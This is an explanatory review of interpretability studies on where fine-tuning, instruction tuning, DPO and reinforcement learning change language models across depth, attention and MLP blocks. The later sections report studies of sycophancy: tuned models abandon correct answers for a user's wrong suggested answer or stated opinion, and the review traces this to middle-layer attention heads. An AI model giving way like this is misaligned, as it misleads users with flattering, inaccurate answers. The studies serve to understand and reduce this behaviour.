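
For each run, Billa compared hidden states before and after training on 290 short inputs, at relative depths of 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 1.00. One measure was 1 − CKA. The other was Procrustes distance, which involves these steps:

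1. Average each input's hidden states over its tokens, and stack the results as rows of a matrix X (before training) and Y (after).
2. Subtract the average row from each matrix and scale both matrices to a Frobenius norm of 1.
3. Find the rotation or reflection R that brings Y closest to X.
4. Compute the remaining distance, ‖X − YR‖.

The result is 0 if the two sets of states have the same shape and √2, about 1.41, if they are essentially uncorrelated. Billa fitted a straight line to the seven distances, and a positive slope means change tends to grow toward the output. Under ordinary training, including runs with LoRA or a frozen lower half, 189 of 190 slopes were positive, and the exception, a CodeGen run, had a slope of −0.03. Slopes were also positive in all 12 further runs on models with 1.3 to 6.9 billion parameters, although the runs above 1.4 billion used only LoRA.

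Profiles with very different shapes can all have a positive slope. In GPT-2 medium, causal language modelling produced a distance of only 0.147 at depth 0.90 but 0.795 at the output, so most of the growth came after depth 0.90. When Billa trained Pythia-160m with SimCSE, the distance reached 1.18 at depth 0.40 and stayed near that level until it fell to 0.571 at the output. The fitted slope was still positive, at 0.418, because the first point was very low. The paper describes the 189 profiles as monotonic or nearly so, which is wrong for this one.

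The runs with a frozen lower half provide some evidence of accumulation. In BERT-base trained on masked language modelling, the states at depth 0.40 still changed by 0.090 with the layers up to that point frozen, compared with 0.113 in the standard run. The change must have entered below the frozen layers, presumably through the token embeddings.

### Giving every layer the same relative update

Billa's main test is the *equal-step control*. After each optimizer step, it rescales each layer's update *u* to the same fraction τ of the norm of that layer's weights W:

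W(new) = W + τ · (‖W‖ / ‖u‖) · u, with τ = 0.001

Every layer then moves by 0.1% of its own weight norm per step, in the direction of the optimizer's update. If larger updates to late layers were the only reason for the slope, it should disappear. The slope disappeared in some runs but became steeper in others.

| Model | Objective | Standard slope | Equal-step slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Causal language modelling | 0.513 | 0.605 |
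| GPT-2 medium | SimCSE | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| OPT-125m | Causal language modelling | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-125m | SimCSE | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| BERT-base | SimCSE | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| CodeGen-350M | Causal language modelling | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | Causal language modelling | 0.131 | about 0 |
| Pythia-160m | SimCSE | 0.418 | −0.106 |

The GPT-2 result for causal language modelling is strong evidence that update size isn't the full explanation. Billa interprets slopes that survive equalizing the steps as a sign of depth structure in the model itself. But changes still accumulate when the steps are equal. Late states can differ most because they contain the effects of more altered layers, as in the version of the four-layer example where every layer changed equally. A surviving slope therefore doesn't prove that the late layers hold what is needed for the objective.

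The slopes that vanished are also hard to interpret. Billa chose τ to produce about as much total change as standard training, but many equal-step runs changed the hidden states far more. For OPT-125m trained with SimCSE, the distance at depth 0.10 rose from 0.009 to 1.19, close to the maximum of 1.41. Once the early states have changed that much, the change has little room to grow with depth. Billa suggests that SimCSE gives the early layers of causal models almost no gradient, so the control magnifies noise there. In Pythia's causal language modelling run, the slope is zero even though the distance rises from 0.373 at the first depth to 0.956 at depth 0.40, then falls to 0.479 at the output.

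The comparison is also flawed because Billa's standard runs use lower learning rates for lower layers, while the equal-step runs start from a uniform rate, so the runs differ in more than the rescaling. This extra difference has little effect. Billa also published profiles for ordinary runs at a uniform rate, and lines fitted to those have slopes of about 0.52 for GPT-2 and 0.13 for Pythia on causal language modelling, and 0.31 for OPT on SimCSE, all close to the standard results.

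### Sequential and parallel blocks

Some of the differences between models correlate with how attention and the MLP are arranged within each layer. In a *sequential* design, used by Llama, GPT-2 and OPT, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has updated it. In a *parallel* design, used by Pythia and CodeGen, attention and the MLP read the same input, and the layer adds their outputs.

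In the smaller models with sequential blocks, 10 of 12 equal-step slopes were positive, and both exceptions used SimCSE. With parallel blocks, only CodeGen's two language-modelling objectives had clearly positive slopes. Billa tentatively suggests that sequential layers depend more closely on one another, so layers at different depths develop more specialized roles. The models also differ in pretraining data and tokenizers, so the block design may not be the cause.

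The order of OPT and Pythia reversed at the larger scale, although Billa describes the gap as narrowing. On causal language modelling, the equal-step slope fell from 0.296 in OPT-125m to 0.099 in OPT-1.3B, while in Pythia it rose from about 0 at 160 million parameters to 0.265 at 1.4 billion. With only two sizes per family, we can't tell what would happen at 7 billion parameters.

### Steepness and distance from pretraining

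If late layers change because the new objective requires it, objectives that differ more from pretraining should produce steeper profiles. To test this, Billa measured each objective's distance from the pretraining objective with a method that requires no fine-tuning. For each objective, he ran the same batches through the pretrained model and recorded the gradient of the loss at the last hidden state. He then compared these gradients with those of the pretraining objective, using either Procrustes distance or the cosine of the average gradients.

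Distance and slope were positively correlated in 8 of 9 models by the Procrustes measure (p ≈ 0.039) and in all 9 by cosine (p ≈ 0.004). In GPT-2, the average slope was 0.474 for causal language modelling and 0.866 for SimCSE, the most distant objective. Each correlation is based on only four or five objectives. An objective that increases the change in every layer by the same factor will also have a steeper slope, so the correlation may partly reflect the total amount of change rather than where it occurs.

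The training signal can steepen a profile for reasons unrelated to distance, as BERT's next-sentence objective shows. BERT's pretrained output head predicted that one sentence followed the other for 88% of inputs, although this was true for only half. This shared error produced unusually consistent gradients across examples, and BERT-base had an average slope of 1.089, about twice its slope for SimCSE. Distance also did not predict how many layers an objective needed. When Billa unfroze layers from the output downward in BERT and Mamba, the correlation between the two was only 0.13 across six cases.

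### How far this applies to alignment tuning

Most of these models have fewer than 350 million parameters, and the largest in the equal-step runs has 1.4 billion. The study includes nothing comparable to preference tuning. Its closest objective to instruction tuning is causal language modelling, which uses the same next-token loss, but Billa trained on Wikipedia sentences rather than conversations. Billa also averaged the states over short plain-text inputs, which would miss changes specific to chat-template tokens.

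The accumulation of early changes is more likely to carry over to Llama-style models, because they pass every early change through the same kind of residual stream. Accumulation also fits the large SFT experiments by Harada and colleagues, who conclude that updates in the middle layers expand the model's representation space, an effect visible through to the output.

Late layers can accumulate changes from earlier layers and also make useful changes of their own, so Zhou recommends testing tuned late layers on both base and tuned input states. Feeding base states into each tuned layer would measure the first bracket in Wu's formula, which is the change that layer creates. Wu didn't record the extra runs this requires for his LoRA models, so even there the shares of new and inherited change are unknown.

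## Does instruction tuning change attention or the MLPs?

Like a whole layer, the attention block and the MLP inside it can each create a change or pass on one made earlier. Suppose a user asks for an answer entirely in capital letters. The base model often answers in ordinary text, while the tuned model uses capitals. Tuning may have changed the attention heads so that they carry the instruction to the position where the model writes its answer. Or the heads may already have carried this information in the base model, and tuning changed how the MLPs respond to it.

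Instruction tuning changes both attention and MLP weights, so finding a change in one doesn't rule out a change in the other. An attention head can also start attending to different words without any change to its own weights, because it computes its queries and keys from a residual stream that earlier MLPs may have altered. To tell which weights are responsible, researchers have to move or train each kind separately. Results so far suggest that the MLPs hold more of the new behaviour and that attention carries the signal, but the main experiment tested only part of each attention head.

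### How Weight Patching scores a head or a neuron

Sun and colleagues copied the tuned weights of a single head or neuron into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model's internal response to an instruction towards the tuned model's. They applied this method, called Weight Patching, to base/tuned pairs of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. The instructions came from six IFEval tasks, such as writing in capitals, avoiding commas, adding a title and putting the answer in quotation marks.

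An instruction to avoid commas applies to the whole answer, so no single next-token prediction shows whether the model is following it. The researchers therefore look for an internal sign that the model has registered the instruction:

1. **Extract an instruction direction.** They run the tuned model on prompts with the instruction and on the same prompts without it. At each layer, the average difference between the two residual-stream states gives a direction *v*.
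2. **Choose an anchor layer.** They add each layer's direction to the base model's residual stream at that layer. The layer where this recovers most of the tuned model's accuracy becomes the anchor.
3. **Measure the anchor gap.** For a model M and prompt *x*, F(M, x) is the similarity between the state at the anchor layer and *v*. The gap is G(x) = F(tuned, x) − F(base, x).
4. **Copy one component.** They replace the weights of one head or neuron *c* in the base model with the tuned versions.
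5. **Score the component.** The score is the share of the gap that the copied weights restore, averaged over prompts:

E(c) = average of [F(base with tuned c, x) − F(base, x)] / G(x)

For example, if the similarity is 0.20 in the base model and 0.70 in the tuned model, the gap is 0.50. If giving one neuron its tuned weights raises the base model's similarity to 0.25, that neuron closes 10% of the gap.

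The default anchor was layer 17 of 28 in the 3B model, layer 20 of 32 in the 8B model and layer 27 of 40 in the 13B model, or 61% to 68% of the way through the layers. This is close to the depth where Harada and colleagues found the strongest link between weight change and improvement. However, the anchor marks where the instruction signal is easiest to use, and the weights that produce the signal may lie much earlier.

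### Scoring hundreds of thousands of neurons

The 3B model has 229,376 MLP neurons. Testing them one at a time took about 25 hours on three graphics cards, and the 13B model took about 20 days. For neurons, Sun and colleagues therefore rely mainly on a first-order approximation:

A(c) = average of [ Σ Δθₚ · ∂F(base, x)/∂θₚ ] / G(x)

The sum runs over all the weights *p* in the component. Each term multiplies how far tuning moved a weight by the gradient of the anchor similarity with respect to that weight. The same gradients are used for every neuron, so the calculation takes less than half a minute even for the 13B model. It assumes that the gradients stay constant as the weights move from their base to their tuned values, which may not hold for larger changes.

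The approximation found about two-thirds of the 20 heads that exact patching ranked highest. For the top 1,000 neurons, the overlap was 80% in the 3B model, 53% in the 8B model and 49% in the 13B model. The neuron maps for the larger models are therefore uncertain in detail. Copying a whole group of highly ranked neurons into the base model still tests that group directly, even if its members were chosen by an approximate score.

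### Shallow neurons, middle heads and late neurons

On the capital-letters task, Weight Patching gave the highest scores to neurons in shallow layers. When Sun and colleagues instead patched activations from the tuned model into the base model, attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them scored highest. The two methods' top-scoring components had little overlap in any of the three Llama models.

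The researchers also disabled groups of components in the tuned model and copied the same groups into the base model. For components after the anchor, they chose the groups by how much closer each component brought the base model's next-token probabilities to the tuned model's. The effects on the capital-letters task were:

| Group | Disabled in the tuned model | Copied into the base model |
|---|---|---|
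| Heads before the anchor | Accuracy falls sharply | Little recovery |
| Neurons before the anchor | Accuracy falls sharply | Much stronger recovery |
| Heads after the anchor | Some heads matter | Little recovery |
| Neurons after the anchor | Accuracy collapses quickly | Large recovery |

They conclude that shallow neurons create the instruction signal, middle-layer heads gather and deliver it, and late neurons turn it into text. When they decoded the late neurons' weights into vocabulary, they found words related to the task, such as terms for capitalization. Decoding the shallow neurons gave more abstract results. A second task, adding a title, showed the same contrast between heads and neurons at all three sizes.

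After tuning, the ten most important heads also attended much more to each instruction token than they did in the base models. This increase is consistent with attention learning to read instructions, but copying the heads' weights had little effect by itself, so much of the extra attention may be a response to what the shallow neurons have already written.

In the MLPs, tuning may act more on what makes a neuron respond than on what it writes, which also complicates the idea that attention reads and MLPs write. Ranking neurons by the changes in their gate weights alone, or their up weights alone, reproduced much of the full ranking. Ranking them by their down weights, which determine what a neuron writes, reproduced it much less well. Copying the neurons chosen by gate and up scores together restored the most behaviour. The weight changes also fit this interpretation, since the 3B model's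 gate weights changed especially strongly relative to their original size.

The six tasks use mostly different neurons. When Sun and colleagues copied the top 2,000 shallow neurons for one task into the base model, performance on that task usually improved most, with smaller effects on the others. So the tasks share an arrangement of stages rather than one set of instruction-following neurons. No single shallow neuron accounts for the behaviour, but disabling a fairly small set can make performance collapse. A method that scores neurons one at a time could miss some that matter only in combination.

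### Linking the neurons to the heads

If the shallow neurons provide input to the middle-layer heads, tracing backwards from the heads should lead to the same neurons. To test this, Sun and colleagues took the 20 heads ranked highest by activation patching. For each head, they calculated which change in its input would most increase the anchor similarity, then listed the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes contributed most to that change.

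On the capital-letters task in the 3B model, these lists shared an average of 51% of their neurons with the list from Weight Patching, and the list for the best-matching head shared 78%. The average over all six tasks was 35%, with similar figures for the 8B and 13B models. Two random lists of 200 neurons would share far less than 1%.

The agreement is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest because both methods multiply the same weight changes by sensitivities to the same anchor. A neuron that changed a lot is therefore more likely to score highly in both. The overlap shows that the signal could pass from these neurons through these heads, but the heads may also receive important input that the anchor doesn't measure.

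### Did the experiment underestimate attention?

Weight Patching copies all of a neuron's weights but only the query and output weights of an attention head, leaving the head's key and value weights as they were in the base model. Sun and colleagues chose this because several heads share each set of keys and values in the newer Llama models, so copying a set would change more than one head. But if tuning taught the heads to recognize instructions through their keys, this method would miss much of the effect. Copying complete heads in Llama-2-13B, where every head has its own keys and values, would be a fairer test.

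The groups also differ in size. In the 3B model, the copied part of a head contains 786,432 weights, about 85 times as many as a neuron. But there are only 672 heads, so copying the top 5% of neurons moves four times as many weights as copying the top 5% of heads. The researchers restored between 1% and 5% of each type, so some of the neurons' advantage could come from moving more weights. Their comparison with randomly selected components shows that the ranking matters but doesn't correct for this difference.

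The results from choosing the anchor also raise doubts about how much the late neurons need to change. To choose it, the researchers added the instruction direction to the base models. These models had often scored near zero on the tasks, but with the added direction they came close to the tuned models, and the 3B model slightly exceeded its tuned version on two tasks. The weights after the anchor were unchanged, so the base model's late layers can already turn a clear signal into capitals or a title. Copying tuned late neurons also helps, perhaps because they can produce the format from a weaker signal.

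The six tasks all concern the form of an answer. Sun and colleagues dropped the other IFEval tasks because their directions were too weak for reliable analysis, so the results may not extend to instructions that depend more on content. They also report a similar contrast between heads and neurons in Gemma 2 2B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-3B on the capital-letters task. They didn't separate early from late components in those tests, so the tests provide little evidence about the order of the stages. Comparisons of official Llama releases also can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training.

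### Training only the attention or only the MLP weights

A simpler experiment is to fine-tune one kind of block and freeze the other. Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment* as a pilot for their method of learning which layers matter. They tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, using only supervised training. They tested its knowledge with MMLU and had GPT-4o grade its replies to two sets of prompts, Vicuna (single questions) and MT-Bench (longer conversations).

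The last column below shows the calculated number of weights each run would train if all of them used LoRA at rank 32, the paper's setting for its standard LoRA runs. At this rank, a LoRA add-on for a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns has 32(*m* + *n*) weights.

| Trained matrices | MMLU | Vicuna | MT-Bench | Trainable weights at rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value | 42.65 | 5.13 | 3.35 | 25.2 million |
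| Query, key, value, output | 42.03 | 5.21 | 3.31 | 33.6 million |
| MLP (gate, up, down) | 43.06 | 5.40 | 3.41 | 46.4 million |
| All linear layers | 43.18 | 5.43 | 3.45 | 81.1 million |

On both conversation tests, Vicuna and MT-Bench, training the MLPs alone scored within 0.04 points of training everything. Training all the attention matrices but nothing else fell short by 0.22 on Vicuna and 0.14 on MT-Bench. Shi and colleagues call this drop notable and take it as a sign that the components contribute differently to alignment.

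The paper doesn't report whether the runs had equal numbers of trainable weights. If they used the same rank, the MLP run had 38% more trainable weights than the attention run, because the MLP matrices are larger. A fairer comparison would raise the attention rank from 32 to about 44. The extra capacity might not explain the result, since adding the output matrix to the query, key and value matrices improved one conversation score and lowered the other. But the differences are small enough that the imbalance matters.

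Random variation is another concern. In a later experiment, Shi and colleagues report MT-Bench scores of both 4.33 and 4.15 for what appears to be the same tuned model. That 0.18 difference is larger than the MT-Bench gap between attention-only and all-layer training in the pilot. They averaged their scores over three evaluations, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary across training runs.

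The pilot also lacks scores for the untuned model, so it can't show what share of the improvement each block achieved. Attention-only training would have produced 94% of the gain from training every layer if the base model scored 2 on Vicuna, but only 49% if it scored 5. The all-layer run isn't an upper limit either, because full fine-tuning on the same data reached 5.83 on Vicuna and 3.71 on MT-Bench. In this experiment, the MLPs had a modest advantage as a place to learn assistant behaviour, but attention-only training can produce fairly similar scores.

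### What happens to attention patterns

An earlier paper, *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), compared attention in the first LLaMA models and two tuned descendants, Alpaca and Vicuna. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 machine-written instruction examples, and Vicuna (after which the test prompts above are named) on 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Neither had preference training, so these pairs isolate the effect of instruction tuning better than the official Llama releases do.

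The researchers fed the models about 150 short sentences from science articles. For each layer, they averaged the attention patterns of all the heads into a table in which row *i* shows how word *i* divides its attention among the words. They compared the tables A and B from two models using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another:

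D(A, B) = ½ Σ [KL(Aᵢ‖Bᵢ) + KL(Bᵢ‖Aᵢ)]

The paper calls this the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the formula is a symmetric version of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues used the divergence between two releases of Vicuna 13B, which had the same training data and minor technical differences, as a reference for a small change.

Instruction tuning changed attention on plain sentences little. Attention in Alpaca 7B, Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 7B differed from LLaMA's by no more than the reference value, and only Vicuna 13B exceeded it. Moving from a 7B to a 13B model changed attention much more than tuning did.

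The researchers then put a request to translate or paraphrase in front of each sentence and measured how this changed each model's attention among the words of the sentence. Attention changed in all the models, including untuned LLaMA, especially in their shallower layers. In the deeper layers the effect faded in LLaMA but grew stronger in Alpaca and Vicuna. A prefix of five random words didn't produce this difference, so extra text at the start wasn't enough to cause it.

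These results suggest that instructions already affect attention in the base model and that tuning extends this effect to deeper layers. They don't show that heads learned to attend to the instruction, because Gao and colleagues measured attention only within the original sentence. Averaging over heads would also hide a large change in a few of them, the kind of change Sun and colleagues found. The later paper cites another early study, *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* by Wu, Yao and colleagues, for the finding that instruction tuning alters how models route information about goals, actions and constraints.

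### Rival accounts or successive steps?

The two accounts mostly describe successive steps, in which attention picks out the instruction and MLPs then produce the response. Disabling either the important heads or the important neurons stops a tuned model from following the instruction, so the behaviour needs both. In the Llama models, however, shallow MLPs also seem to help pick out the instruction. They may respond to a phrase such as "in capital letters" by adding a signal at those tokens that makes them easier for middle-layer heads to detect.

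The accounts conflict on how much of the learning takes place in each kind of weight. Weight Patching attributes clearly more of it to the MLPs, but leaves out the attention keys and values. The training experiment includes them and attributes only slightly more to the MLPs. The MLP weights also change more in relative terms, which is weak evidence that more of the learning takes place there.

A direct test would be to copy all the tuned MLP weights into the base model without changing its attention weights. If the middle-layer heads then attended to the instruction as they do in the tuned model, their new attention patterns would come from the MLPs. If their patterns stayed the same, the attention weights, probably including those for the keys, would have to change for the model to process instructions properly.

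## Do preference tuning and reinforcement learning change attention or the MLPs?

Researchers have traced some behaviour changes to the MLPs and others to attention. The clearest changes are in the MLPs' outputs to the residual stream when DPO makes a model less toxic or when tuning teaches it to refuse harmful requests. When reinforcement learning makes a model easier to sway with a suggested answer, most of the change passes through attention. Nearly all of this evidence comes from activations, which show where a change takes effect. The weights responsible may be in other blocks.

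### DPO and toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of what DPO does inside a network in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell toxic from non-toxic comments using the final hidden states of GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model that is tiny by current standards. The probe's weights give a "toxic direction" in the residual stream.

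Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 neurons whose vectors aligned most closely with the toxic direction. The top vectors decoded mostly into insults, swear words and sexual terms.

They then ran DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, an automated toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors barely changed. Their neurons became less active because the residual stream now reached those layers with a consistent offset, which moved it out of the region where the neurons respond.

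The offset seems to come from many tiny changes in earlier MLPs. Most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, and GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative value instead of zero. DPO moved most of the neurons' vectors in the direction opposite to the offset. Multiplying these changes by the inactive neurons' negative values reversed them, so together they pushed the stream in the direction of the offset. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO makes small changes to many neurons because it penalizes departures from the starting model. They compared the offset only with changes in MLP vectors, so attention may also have contributed.

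Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity comes from changes in the toxic neurons. They trained four pretrained models with DPO on the same kind of data. Then, in each original pretrained model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO and measured toxicity again.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction | Four groups patched |
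|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

Reduced activation of toxic neurons therefore explains only a small part of how DPO lowers toxicity, especially in Llama and Gemma. This corrects the last step of the earlier account, that the offset works by keeping toxic neurons from firing. The more general finding that DPO makes small changes across the whole network still holds.

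Yang and colleagues also patched a much larger set of neurons (last column of the table). They sorted neurons by whether their vectors point towards or away from the toxic direction, and by whether their activity was positive or negative before DPO. In these four groups, activity fell in neurons that point towards toxicity and rose in neurons that point away from it. Patching all four groups reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and had a larger effect than DPO in the other two models.

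That result is less impressive than it looks because the four groups contain every neuron whose output became less toxic, which is 52% to 58% of the neurons in a model. The patch leaves out the rest, whose output became more toxic. A better test of the idea used no information from the DPO models. The researchers shifted 55% of the neurons in each pretrained model by 1%, up or down depending on which way their vectors point. Toxicity fell at least as far as it did with DPO, but the models' text matched real Wikipedia sentences less closely.

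Many small shifts in MLP activity are therefore enough to make a model less toxic. But the researchers patched only MLP activity, not any weights, so the experiments don't show how much of what DPO learns is stored in the MLP weights. The researchers also applied DPO directly to a pretrained model with one narrow aim, whereas a chat model usually goes through DPO after SFT and on much broader preferences.

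### Refusal in the late MLPs

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured both kinds of block in 18 base/tuned pairs from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Their method adapts the logit lens. At any point in the network, they decode the residual state *h* into a score *z* for each token and compare a set R of words typical of refusals with a set C typical of compliance:

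RES(*h*) = log Σ exp *z*(R) − log Σ exp *z*(C)

Each sum runs over the words in one set. The result is called the refusal evidence score. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the refusal words' total probability to the other set's, so a score of 0 means the two sets are equally likely.

The refusal *writing* score of a block is the change in RES when the block adds its output:

RWS = RES(after the block) − RES(before the block)

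A block might favour refusal words on every prompt, so Weng and colleagues subtract its average RWS on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. For example, if an MLP raises RES by 2.0 on harmful prompts and by 0.5 on harmless ones, its harm-selective writing is 1.5. They add these differences over all layers to get one total for the MLPs and another for attention.

The MLP total was higher in the tuned model than in the base model in all 18 pairs. The attention total rose in only 12 pairs and was below the MLP total in every tuned model, partly because attention blocks in different layers still largely cancel one another after tuning, while the MLPs mostly push in the same direction. The final quarter of the network contributed a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive writing in base models and 64% in tuned ones.

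Linear probes could already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, more easily from the attention outputs than from the MLP outputs. The probes did not systematically improve after tuning, so the models seem to have learned a response to harmful requests that they could already detect.

The choice of words for R and C could have produced these results. To check this, Weng and colleagues repeated the comparison with four vocabularies in each of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B), for a total of 12 configurations. One vocabulary was the original list, and another was the single token "I", which opens many refusals. The other two used the three or eight tokens that best separated actual refusals from actual answers. MLP writing increased with tuning in all 12 configurations and exceeded attention writing in 11. The exception was Qwen3-8B with the eight-token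 lists, where attention writing was slightly higher (7.73 against 7.16). The last layer had the most MLP writing in 11 of the 12 configurations.

However, all 12 configurations share a weakness with the main comparison. The researchers gave the tuned models their chat template and measured them just before the first word of the answer, but measured the base models at the end of the prompt. In a separate control with six pairs, they gave both models in each pair the same plain text and measured them at the same token.

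| Base/tuned pair | MLP total, base | MLP total, tuned | Share in last quarter, base | Share in last quarter, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

The increase in MLP writing still appears in all six pairs, but its shift to the late layers still appears in only two. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layer with the most writing even moved earlier, from a relative depth of 0.74 to 0.58. It is therefore much safer to claim that tuning strengthens refusal in the MLPs than to claim that it does so in the late MLPs. The shift to late layers may mainly reflect how tuned models behave in their chat format.

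The MLPs may also act on a signal from attention. Weng and colleagues ran tuned models on harmless prompts but replaced the attention outputs in a few layers with those from matching harmful prompts. In Gemma-4-12B, the number of refusals rose from 14 to 58 out of 100. When they also restored the original MLP outputs in certain later layers, it fell to 16. On the refusal score, restoring the MLP outputs undid 64% to 82% of the shift in three models but less than 20% in Qwen3.5-9B. Restoring randomly chosen later MLPs also undid some of the shift, though less of it, so the path isn't confined to a few specific layers.

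This experiment involves only tuned models, so it doesn't show which part of the path changed during tuning. The 18 pairs also don't separate preference tuning from the SFT that usually comes before it.

### Suggested answers and middle-layer attention

The best evidence that preference tuning and reinforcement learning change attention comes from comparing neighbouring checkpoints. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (*Many Biases, One Circuit*, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as the user writing "I think the answer is B" when B is wrong. They define a model's susceptibility as how much the cue raises the probability of the wrong option.

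Susceptibility to cues toward the wrong option was modestly higher at the final checkpoint, trained with verifiable rewards, than at the DPO checkpoint in 12 of 13 tests on Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 models. In both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, moderately strong cues raised the probability of the wrong option by about 0.07 more after reinforcement learning than before it.

To find out whether attention was responsible, the researchers exchanged *attention patterns*, the strengths with which positions draw on earlier ones, between the two checkpoints. They ran one checkpoint on a prompt but forced six middle layers to use the pattern that the other checkpoint, the donor, had produced on the same prompt. Every other calculation used the first checkpoint's own weights. The layers were 10 to 15 of 32 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo. They then calculated the share of the difference that the swap transferred,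 where S is susceptibility:

M = [S(with the swap) − S(without it)] / [S(donor) − S(without it)]

Suppose a cue raises the probability of the wrong option by 0.20 in the DPO checkpoint and by 0.28 in the final one. If the increase in the DPO checkpoint rises to 0.25 with the final checkpoint's patterns, M is (0.25 − 0.20)/(0.28 − 0.20), or about 0.63. The measured values were between 0.61 and 0.73 across both models and both directions of the swap, so the final checkpoint became less susceptible to the cue when it was given the DPO checkpoint's patterns.

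Swapping patterns in other layers had much less effect, but it took a second round of controls to show this. Gupta and colleagues had set a threshold in advance for how much more effect the middle layers had to have than randomly chosen ones, and the Tulu results did not meet it. Some of the random sets included layer 17, which contains an important head further along the same path, and those sets transferred 63% to 74% of the difference. The second round excluded the layers already implicated, and all 20 new random sets in each model transferred less than 30%. The swaps were tested on only 57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo.

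An attention pattern depends on both the attention weights and the layer's input, which includes the output of earlier MLPs. When the researchers exchanged only the queries, they transferred 54% to 57% of the difference in OLMo. In Tulu, exchanging queries, keys or values separately transferred between 33% and 50%, with queries the highest. The middle layers of the final checkpoint thus seem to compute different queries, either because their query matrices changed or because their input did.

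Earlier weight-copying experiments in the study favour the second explanation, at least for SFT. In Tulu's SFT checkpoint, the researchers replaced the query and output weights of the six heads most involved in following cues with those of the base model. The checkpoint then chose the cued wrong option on 81% to 82% of prompts, compared with 80% before. Copying the heads' key and value weights, which Sun and colleagues had not tested, made no difference either.

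Copying in the other direction, from the SFT checkpoint to the base model, did have an effect. Replacing the MLP weights in just the base model's first two layers raised its rate in chat format from 21% to 57%. Those two MLPs may simply help the model handle a chat template, since its accuracy without a cue also rose, from 3% to 22%. Even so, altered MLP weights can partly switch on this attention-based behaviour, much like the shallow neurons that feed the middle heads in instruction following. The copies compare only the base model and SFT, so the weights behind the later reinforcement-learning effect remain unidentified.

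Prompt format affects this result as much as it did for refusal. In chat format, tuning seems to make four of six models more likely to abandon a correct answer. In plain text, which base models can also process, the increase disappears or reverses in three of those four.

### Heads that carry the user's opinion

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) identified a similar part of the network with a different method. The study used questions that a tuned model answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion. It took the hidden state at the last prompt token from the run without the opinion and patched it into the run with the opinion.

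Patching could also restore the original answer simply by overwriting the model's choice of letter. To test this, the researchers used a control prompt that states no opinion but swaps the letters of two answer options, so the model again changes its letter, this time for a good reason. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching affected this control only from layer 17 onwards, whereas it began to work around layer 12 when the prompt stated an opinion. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model settles on an answer.

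A small set of attention heads in those earlier layers carries the opinion. Disabling them removed most of the model's agreement with wrong opinions and barely affected its accuracy on ordinary questions. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the model answered trivia questions in its own words, so the heads don't just copy an answer letter. In Mistral and Gemma, more heads carried the opinion.

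Tulu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct share a base model, and layers 10 to 15, whose attention patterns transferred susceptibility, overlap with the layers where the opinion arrives. Gupta and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues also found the opinion heads in the base model, and that post-training strengthened their effect. That would fit a mechanism that pretraining builds and later training strengthens, but a stronger effect doesn't show that the heads' own weights changed.

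The sycophancy result also shows a limit of the refusal score. Chen and colleagues found the opinion at layer 12 with patching, but the logit lens showed nothing before layer 17. Information can affect the answer before it takes a form that the output head can decode. The refusal score uses the same kind of decoding, so it may attribute a decision entirely to a late MLP when earlier attention heads had largely determined it. The toxicity probe has a related bias because it comes from the final layer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why their largest effects were in late layers.

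### Absolute and relative weight change

When comparing weights before and after training, whether attention or the MLP changed more depends on the measure. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 41.9 million attention weights and 176.2 million MLP weights. Suppose training changes the attention weights by a root-mean-square average of 0.00012 and the MLP weights by 0.00010. Attention then changes more per weight, but the MLP changes more in total because it has over four times as many weights.

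| Measure | Attention | MLP | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical change per weight | 0.00012 | 0.00010 | Attention |
| Absolute change, ‖ΔW‖ | 0.78 | 1.33 | MLP |
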